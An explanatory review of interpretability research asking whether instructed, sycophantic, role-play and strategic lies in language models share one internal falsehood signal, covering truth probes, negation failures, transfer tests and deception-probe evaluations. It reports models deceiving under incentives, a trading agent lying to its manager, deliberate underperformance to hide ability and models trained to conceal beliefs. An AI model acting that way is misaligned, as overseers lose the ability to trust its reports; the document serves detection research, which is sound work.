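# Do instructed lies, sycophancy and strategic deception share one internal signal of falsehood in language models?

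## What a shared signal would be and how it is tested

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a false sentence while it has the correct answer available. For example, most current models answer "Canberra" when simply asked for the capital of Australia, but a model can still write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in other settings. This is an instructed lie if the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. It is a sycophantic lie if the model is telling a user who is sure the capital is Sydney what they want to hear. It is a role-play falsehood if a badly informed character in a story says it, and strategic deception if the model says it to win points in a game against the person asking. Researchers disagree about whether the model's computation is the same in all four settings, and in particular whether one internal signal marks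 the sentence as false in each.

One line in a prompt can make a model lie, so researchers can collect thousands of instructed lies and use them to build detectors. But people who work on AI safety are mainly worried about lies a model tells for a goal of its own, and good examples of those are scarce. A detector built from instructed lies will catch them only if both kinds of lie produce the same signal inside the model.

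A model that deceives when instructed will not necessarily deceive as often without instruction. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived often when instructed but much less when it had only an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro still deceived heavily without instruction. These results don't settle whether the two kinds of deception share an internal signal, because different triggers could still activate the same mechanism.

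The main reason to expect any trace is an argument about consistency from *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026). A model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, but deceiving only when nobody will notice, or inventing a plausible excuse, probably requires a stable internal representation of the truth it is hiding. The argument is weakest for the simplest cases, such as a one-word answer of "Sydney", because the model has no story to keep consistent.

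### Lying and belief

*What Is Lying* (Fallis, 2009) defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. On this account, an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" on stage makes no assertion and so does not lie, because the norm "Do not say what you believe to be false" is not in effect during a play. Fallis's definition does not require an intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition is universally accepted, but that the most widely accepted one does require the speaker to intend that someone else believe the statement.

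Work on language models mostly uses a shorter rule. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false, a rule they trace to Fallis. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use nearly the same wording but acknowledge that in everyday usage, lying typically also requires an intent to deceive. The short rule leaves out Fallis's condition about the norm of conversation. Under his full definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request may be no more of a liar than the actor. Under the short rule, the answer depends on whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that the beliefs are those of the default assistant, the persona a model shows when no prompt gives it another. They choose this standard because users meet the same false content whatever the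 model's reason for producing it. Whether role-play and trained reflexes should be called lies remains in dispute.

"Belief" also needs a definition that can be checked, and researchers usually establish what a model believes by first asking it neutrally. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, define a model's belief as what it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers to each question from the default assistant, with some randomness, and discard questions that the assistant does not answer correctly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ask a model multiple-choice science questions with no context, then repeat them with an invented biography in which the user claims expertise and states an answer. They count a sycophantic lie only when the model abandons its first answer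 for the user's. These checks separate lies from ignorance. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken when it says so, not lying, and a lie detector should not flag the statement.

The method's weakness is that it measures a model's belief in one context and assumes the same belief holds in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt may change what a model takes to be true, so an apparent lie may be sincere. Cooney and colleagues therefore require that the model know it is lying in the context where it lies. A neutral question asked elsewhere cannot establish this, yet their own set of prompted lies also relies on neutral questions. They treat that set mainly as a tool for comparing detectors.

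### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. Most of the research here uses the residual stream, a vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta used in much of this work, that vector has 8,192 entries, so each token corresponds to a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If a property such as truth varies along a line through that space, the line is called a direction for that property.

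A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. The weights w define a direction, and there are two common ways to find them. The difference-of-means method sets w to the average activation over lies minus the average over honest answers. Logistic regression chooses w and a constant b so that the predicted probability of a lie, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), best fits the labels.

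Difference-of-means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains that this can happen if the direction for truth is not perpendicular to the direction for some unrelated feature. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to cancel interference from that feature, which improves classification but turns the weights away from the truth direction. Interventions on LLaMA-2-13B support this explanation. When Marks and Tegmark took a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations on false statements about Spanish words, the model's true-or-false output moved 77% of the way to its output for true statements. The logistic-regression direction moved it 13% of the way.

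Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product w₁·w₂ divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In n dimensions their cosine is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions, so a value that looks modest can be far above chance. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared directions from instructed lies with directions from spontaneous ones, where the scenario gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The cosine was 0.519 for fabricated answers and 0.435 for omissions, or angles of roughly 59 and 64 degrees, so the directions have something in common but are clearly not the same.

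Plain cosine can mislead because it counts all dimensions equally, whereas activations vary a great deal along a few dimensions and hardly at all along the rest. For example, two probes in two dimensions with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the second weight hardly affects any score, and the probes rank almost every example alike. Weighting each dimension by its variance changes the cosine from −0.8 to 0.998. Ying and colleagues apply the general form of this correction, replacing w₁·w₂ with w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, and adjusting the lengths to match. Across their pairs of datasets, the corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for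 plain cosine. Reports that two truth directions are "nearly orthogonal" therefore deserve some caution.

### Scoring a probe

The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose a probe gives two lies the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies, so its scores may track something related to lying, but in the wrong direction.

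AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks answers, but using the probe as a detector also requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, the probe in the example catches one of the two lies and wrongly flags one of the two honest answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, is 0.5, no better than chance. A threshold of 0.6 raises it to 0.75. In a real case described by Al Zami and colleagues, a probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A probe of the same type at an earlier layer scored an AUROC of 0.12 on the same lies.

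### What a probe may be reading

A probe that scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as a lie in all four settings may be detecting falsity, meaning activity that differs according to whether the model takes a statement to be false, whoever makes the statement. It may instead be detecting lying, meaning activity that marks the model's own assertion as contrary to what it takes to be true. Or it may be detecting an intention to deceive somebody. Small changes to the situation are enough to distinguish these three signals.

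| Situation | False by the model's lights | Model asserts what it disbelieves | Model aims to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes that the capital is Sydney, and the model corrects the user | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer, and the model says "Sydney" | yes | yes | no |
| The model agrees with a user who insists on Sydney | yes | yes | unclear |
| The model voices a character who believes it is Sydney | yes | disputed | no |
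| The model says "Sydney" to beat the user in a quiz | yes | yes | yes |
| Asked for the capital, the model replies only that Sydney is the largest city, hoping to mislead | no | no | yes |
| The model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital and says so | no | no | no |

A probe that detects only falsity would succeed in all four of the original settings. Its success would show that the model keeps track of which statements are false, but not whether anything inside the model registers that it is lying. Such a probe would also react to the user's mistake in the first row. Smith and colleagues write that a feature that separates true from false statements, whether or not the model produced them, would be a useful input to a lie detector. They add that a falsehood detector might also respond to words that a researcher has forced into the model's reply. It therefore matters whether test data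 are on-policy, meaning that the model under study generated them itself. Much of the older evidence comes from statements that people wrote.

Intention is even harder to establish. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and they argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label that way. A detector of known falsehoods avoids part of this difficulty, but it misses true statements that mislead, such as the one about Australia's largest city.

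A probe can also succeed without detecting any of these, for example by picking up on wording. Al Zami and colleagues studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Such a denial is a lie only if the model knows the answer. They found that a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's answers. To remove that shortcut, they kept only replies with exactly the same words, 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Any difference a probe finds between these lies and honest denials cannot come from the text of the reply, but it could still come from differences between the questions.

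A probe may also be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. Many training sets pair an honest instruction with a deceptive one and label each example by its instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally common, the rate is ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive], where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. If the model always obeys, the rate is 100%, and the training data cannot distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for the instruction. If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% under the deceptive one, the rate is still 94%.

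*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes confusions of this sort in a deception probe, which flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The suggested explanation is that the probe detected a departure from what the role called for, since a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

### Training on one kind of lie, testing on another

The basic experiment is a table. Researchers train a probe on each kind of lie in turn and test it on every kind, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples of the kind it knows. The other cells show transfer, and a single signal that every probe had found would make them about as high as the diagonal. Luikham's experiment is a small instance, with these AUROC values:

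| | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Trained on spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes transfer well in both directions, and somewhat better from spontaneous to instructed lies. The 0.918 comes from the best-performing setup Luikham found, a probe trained at the last token of the prompt and applied to the response. The experiment covers one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous lies.

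High transfer is equally consistent with a signal of lying and a signal of falsity, because in both columns the model misstates or withholds facts that its prompt supplied. Low transfer from one probe does not show that the model lacks a common signal, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow to find it. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on plain factual statements did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. A direction that worked on all the datasets was therefore available, and the narrower training had failed to find it.

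Even a moderately good score may need a check against luck, because lies and honest answers in a dataset can differ in many incidental ways. Al Zami and colleagues score 1,000 random directions on the same examples and treat a direction's score as more than luck only if it falls outside the middle 95% of the random scores.

### Senses of "shared"

Researchers who say that two kinds of lie share a signal may mean that the same direction in the model's activations marks both, which cosines and transfer tables measure. They may instead mean that the same components produce both, such as attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Or they may mean that the same intervention changes both behaviours. The usual intervention is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations or subtract it while the model writes, and check whether the model lies more or less.

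Two behaviors can share components without sharing a direction, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports that a small set of attention heads carries a "this statement is wrong" signal both when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree. The same heads are active when the model agrees with a user's opinion, where no fact is at stake, but their output then lies along a direction perpendicular to the factual one.

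A direction can also classify statements as true or false accurately but work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues extracted a general truth direction that classified statements well across domains. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

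Luikham's steering results show the reverse pattern, with two geometrically dissimilar directions pushing the model towards the same behaviour. On prompts that only offered an incentive, adding the direction from instructed lies raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while adding the direction from spontaneous lies raised it to 45.9. Both directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that position they are almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, and a probe for spontaneous lies reaches an AUROC of only 0.604. The cosines and the AUROC come from a layer slightly above the ones Luikham steered, so the comparison is not exact.

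### Four views

One view is that a single signal underlies all these falsehoods. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that separates true from false in general predicts the text better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a one-layer toy model. Others think each kind of lie has its own mechanism, and cite probes that fail on new kinds of statement and truth directions that barely align across tasks. Ying and colleagues argue that both views are partly right, because the same model has both broad and narrow truth directions. Smith and colleagues question whether some role-play and conditioned responses are lies at all. They may not be, in which case a low score from a detector would not be an error.

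## The case for one shared signal

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text, which often depends on whether the previous sentence was true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example. If a text has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth, it is likely to add that people used to believe this. If it has just stated that the Earth orbits the sun, it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that can tell which statement is true will predict both continuations better.

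The same holds for sentences about chemistry, football or tax law, so one estimate of truth that works on any topic would save the model from learning a separate one for each. Each token the model writes also becomes input for the next, so a false sentence goes through the same computation whether a user or the model wrote it, and whatever led the model to write it. If this is right, an instructed lie, a sycophantic lie and a strategic lie should all register as false by the time the sentence ends. A detector that reads this estimate of truth would then catch every knowing falsehood, including kinds nobody has collected examples of.

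Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model gives this argument some support. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions further. Nobody rewarded the model for honesty, so prediction alone was enough to produce the signal. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, although a toy model can only show one way the signal could arise.

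The argument is weakest in assuming that because an estimate of whether a statement is true is useful, a model will have only one. A model might predict text almost as well with several rough estimates, each good for certain kinds of sentence, and gain little from merging them. To find out whether models use one estimate or several, researchers have trained probes on some kinds of statement and tested them on others.

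### Early classifiers and the truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded the model's activations at the end of the sentence, and trained a small neural network to classify the sentence as true or false from those activations. They tested the classifier on a topic left out of training, so it could not succeed by learning facts about that topic. Using activations from the best layer, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83% on LLaMA-2-7B. OPT-6.7b averaged only 54% when asked directly whether the sentences were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Its activations therefore contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

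The classifier's scores also reflected more than how probable a sentence was. OPT-6.7b gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", but the classifier scored the false sentence at 0.08 and the true one at 0.64.

The classifier was less accurate on sentences that the model had written. On 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b, accuracy was at most 64%, partly because the classifier labelled about 70% of them true when slightly under half were. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 71%. Despite the paper's title, these false statements were mistakes, not lies in the ordinary sense. Azaria and Mitchell explain that a model can write a sentence that its own activations mark as false because it produces one word at a time and cannot take a word back. For example, GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with the false ending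 "dwarf planet in our solar system" because few true endings were left. The signal may appear only when the sentence is complete, and it does not require the model to have a motive for saying something false.

Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that the classifier failed on sentences containing "not", a more basic flaw. They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

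Marks and Tegmark therefore worked with very simple statements, including negated ones, and compared three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" clustered by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, both kinds of comparison separated along a common direction. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons also scored above 95% on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The two sets of statements share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern, so the probes were probably detecting something close to truth.

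This trend with model size is one of the better arguments for a shared signal. If larger models merge narrow estimates into a general one, the failures of probes on small models are weak evidence about the larger models that matter now.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge in this way. Their interventions distinguish truth from probability less clearly. In the test on Spanish words, the direction from statements about cities had moved LLaMA-2-13B's output 77% of the way from false to true, and training on negated statements as well raised this to 85%. But a direction trained only on likely and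 unlikely text moved it 70% of the way. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in those translation statements, so this test can hardly distinguish them.

### Why negation defeated the early probes

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on "not" by separating two directions that earlier probes had mixed together. They approximate the activation a at the end of a statement as

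a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. t_G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. t_P also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but it points towards the false ones when they contain a negation. Bürger and colleagues find both vectors by least squares, choosing the pair that brings the right-hand side closest to the recorded activations.

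For affirmative statements the formula reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P), and for negated statements to μ + τ(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the gap is negative, and the probe tends to score "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" as false and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

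The formula fits well. In LLaMA-3-8B, t_G accurately classified both affirmative and negated statements on topics left out of training. t_P alone classified affirmative statements well but misclassified nearly every negated one. Adding sentences joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third direction of similar importance, so two dimensions were also enough for more complicated grammar. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

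This removes one of the main objections to a general signal. Probes had failed on negation because their training data were lopsided, and the same activations contained a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences. But t_G may not be the only truth-related direction, and the model may not treat it as a single quantity. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, apparently using features specific to that topic. The general direction might also be a sum of narrower features that happen to agree on simple sentences.

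### The effect of variety

If narrow training data cause poor transfer, more varied data should improve it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. The "hyperplane" is the flat boundary between true and false, at right angles to a truth direction. They first trained a logistic-regression probe on only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the probe reached 82% accuracy on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

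They then trained probes on up to 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three types not used in training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with difference-of-means. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65%. Difference-of-means reached 74% on LLaMA-2-13B-chat and 77% on Mistral-7B.

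Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added types of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each dataset had its own misleading clues. More examples from one dataset would reinforce its clues, while clues from 41 different datasets would tend to cancel out, leaving what the datasets have in common.

An average of 70% is too low for a dependable truth detector. Difference-of-means scored 83% on one set of science questions but 59% on one set of general-knowledge questions. Some of these errors may come from the models not knowing the answers, because the labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether the model believes it. Retraining the entire model to judge correctness reached only 78%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a rough ceiling for the probe.

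The probe's design also leaves some doubt about the word "universal". It read the joined outputs of several attention heads, each chosen because it did best on at least one training dataset. Its boundary could therefore combine several partial signals from different parts of the model. The probe's success on unseen types of task counts against its being only a collection of such signals, but Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the direction to test whether the model uses it.

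### From false statements to lies

All of these probes were trained on statements or answers labelled true or false, so their success on plain facts is little evidence that they detect lying unless they also work when a model has a reason to deceive. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) gave an early hint that they might, using a detector that uses no activations. The detector asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classifies the pattern of answers. The classifier was trained on instructed lies but also worked on sycophantic lies and on lies in sales scenarios. Its AUROC on lies told for a goal was 0.76, according to the summary by Cooney and colleagues. Different kinds of lie therefore seem to have some common effect on what a model says next.

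Bürger and colleagues took 26 role-play scenarios from that work and gave them to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Each came in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without, and neither told the model to lie. In one pair, an estate agent is selling a house that either has no pests or has a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. The model wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts. One of the researchers sorted them by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. A classifier built on t_G labelled 95% of these correctly, though it was trained only on simple true and false sentences. Their later conference slides put this figure at 93.8%. Ordinary logistic regression labelled 79% correctly.

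This is close to what the theory of one signal predicts, since the classifier had never seen a lie told for a purpose. But the test was small. Another 41 replies were ambiguous, and the classifier caught 68% of the lies among them. The model also nearly always lied when it had an incentive and told the truth when it had none, so the classifier might have been detecting the incentive. Only six honest replies came from prompts with an incentive. The classifier got 90% of these right on average over repeated training runs, which is encouraging, but six replies are too few to rule out that explanation.

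*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to extend the idea to strategic deception. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, describe how it works. Each training example gives the model an instruction to be honest or to deceive, followed by a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, presented as the model's own reply and cut off five words before its end. The probe learns to use the activations on the last five tokens before the cut to predict which instruction the model received. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on all its tokens. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

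Cutting the last five words from each statement makes this probe quite different from earlier ones, because the shortened statement is often neither true nor false yet. The probe therefore has little chance to learn the difference between truth and falsity. It learns what changes inside the model when an instruction calls for deception, which could be a signal of lying or a trace of the instruction.

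The important tests are therefore those without an instruction to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on concealed insider trading and on models that deliberately do badly to hide their ability. The trading scenario comes from 2023 work by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. A model acting as a stock trader receives an illegal tip, trades on it, and then tells its manager that the decision came from market analysis. Nobody tells it to lie to the manager, so a probe that only detects orders to deceive should not work there. In the main result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives.

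### A correction to the headline result

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method is supposed to average the token scores within each harmless reply and set a threshold that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and set the threshold at the top 1% of tokens. When they corrected this, detection on the study's role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

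An invented example shows how pooling tokens from different replies can hide false alarms. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and another five harmless replies have 5 tokens each and high scores. The short replies contribute only 25 of the 19,025 tokens, or 0.13%. If the threshold is set so that 1% of all tokens exceed it, it will be lower than the short replies' scores, and the detector will flag all five. The real false alarm rate is then at least 5%, not 1%. Reducing it to 1% requires a higher threshold, which makes the detector miss more lies.

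The mistake matters more for the probe's value as a detector than for the question of a shared signal. The correction does not change how the probe ranks lies against honest replies, so its AUROC stays the same. Catching 73.2% of lies while flagging 1% of harmless replies is also far better than chance. But the corrected figure covers only the role-play scenarios, and the rates for insider trading and underperformance could have fallen by more or less.

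Cooney and colleagues also retrained the probe for each of 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and tested it. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Median balanced accuracy was 0.84, ranging from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.95 on several more capable models. Accuracy tended to rise with the model's general capability, much as Marks and Tegmark's probes had improved with model size.

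The same probe did badly on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a habit or a belief. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies by the same base models to 0.52, and AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Training was not the only cause, because the probe also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to use its knowledge of the user's gender but deny having it (balanced accuracy 0.50, AUROC 0.68). This is an instructed lie, which the probe should handle best, but it is about what the model knows about the user, not about a fact about the world. A shared signal does not by itself explain why such a lie is so much harder to detect than a false answer to a trivia question.

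### Falsity without a liar

Most of the evidence for a shared signal concerns whether a statement is false. Marks and Tegmark leave deception out of their definition of truth. They class a model's reply that Paris is in Egypt as compliance if the prompt asked for an incorrect answer, and an insincere "I like that plan" as deception. Their probes were tested on statements with no particular speaker. In Liu and colleagues' datasets, many of the false answers are wrong options picked at random or convincing errors written by another model. Bürger and colleagues tested lies that the model itself told, but a signal that only tracks whether a sentence is false would have produced the same result.

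The argument from prediction has the same limit. It explains why a model would represent "the sun orbits the Earth" as false, whether the sentence comes from a medieval scholar, a confused user or the model itself. The argument might extend to lying, because novels and court transcripts contain liars, and a model that can tell lies from honest mistakes can better predict what a liar says next. But a model could track whether other speakers are sincere without applying the same computation to its own replies.

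Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe comes closest to a signal of lying, because its training contrasts honest and deceptive instructions. But a high score on a deceptive reply could reflect the falsehood, the intention to mislead, or some other feature of situations that call for deception. Putting the same false sentence in a user's message and in the model's own reply could help narrow this down. A signal of falsehood should appear in both places, and a signal of lying only in the reply.

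## The case for separate mechanisms

Researchers who doubt that there is a single signal agree that probes can often separate true answers from false ones, but they dispute what the probes detect. A probe learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data, and in any one setting many things besides truth can do that. On this view, a model has one set of cues for whether it has recalled a fact correctly, another for whether its arithmetic is right, and perhaps others for bluffing or leaving something out. A probe that seems to detect truth in general is detecting one of these sets, or several combined.

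Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models appear to use different internal circuits for different tasks, and so may also encode whether an answer is right separately for each task. If a model recalls the capital of Australia with one set of components and multiplies numbers with another, there is no obvious reason for it to represent the correctness of both answers in the same way.

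### The failure on "not"

The first strong evidence came from negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B and kept the best of ten probes for each test. They then negated some of the original sentences to produce statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 81–83% accurate on ordinary science sentences, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% accurate on negated ones.

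Levinstein and Herrmann next added the original science sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. The training data now included every fact in the test in its affirmative form and many examples of negation, but the probes' accuracy on negated science sentences reached only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that such a probe might have learned instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They compare the probe to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on sand as a camel. The problem is harder to fix for truth, because researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, and those also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. Adding more of them therefore doesn't separate truth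 from the alternatives.

Training a probe without labels did not help. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, requiring only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and that neither is close to a half. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, accuracy was 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had met the requirements by detecting the word "not".

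Bürger and colleagues' second direction, which reverses under negation, explains scores below chance. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that whether probes fail on negated statements depends on the model. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic, in eight versions of Llama. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The type of probe also made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann found comes from the model, not the probes.

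The test was easy to pass, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, a difference-of-means probe scores above 0.5 whenever the general truth direction is longer than the direction that reverses. A model can therefore fail the test and still have a general direction. LLaMA-2-13B failed on two topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in it.

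Another of Bao and colleagues' results is harder to explain if the mechanisms are separate. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain factual statements generally ranked answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. If each task had only its own signal, the probes trained on MMLU should have done better.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts got negated facts almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0, but transferred well in the middle layers. A researcher who reads only an early layer could therefore mistake one mechanism for two. This cannot explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

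### From one task to another

Orgad and colleagues studied changes of task rather than changes of grammar such as negation. They had four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, write free answers to questions from ten datasets, which included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. They then trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well when trained and tested on the same dataset. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics.

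Most scores between datasets were still above 0.5, but they are weak support for a general signal. Orgad and colleagues counted reversed signals as successes, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, and even then the probes rarely beat a simpler detector on datasets they had not been trained on. That detector ignores the model's internal layers and takes the lowest output score the model gave to any token of the answer, since a model is often less sure of a wrong answer. The probes did better mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, which is why Orgad and colleagues call the truth information in models "skill-specific".

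These results are more directly about error than about lying. A probe trained on sincere mistakes may learn signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between trivia and algebra. However, it seems the model could have recognised some of its errors. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. The datasets therefore mix errors made from ignorance with errors closer to known falsehoods, and the transfer scores do not separate the two.

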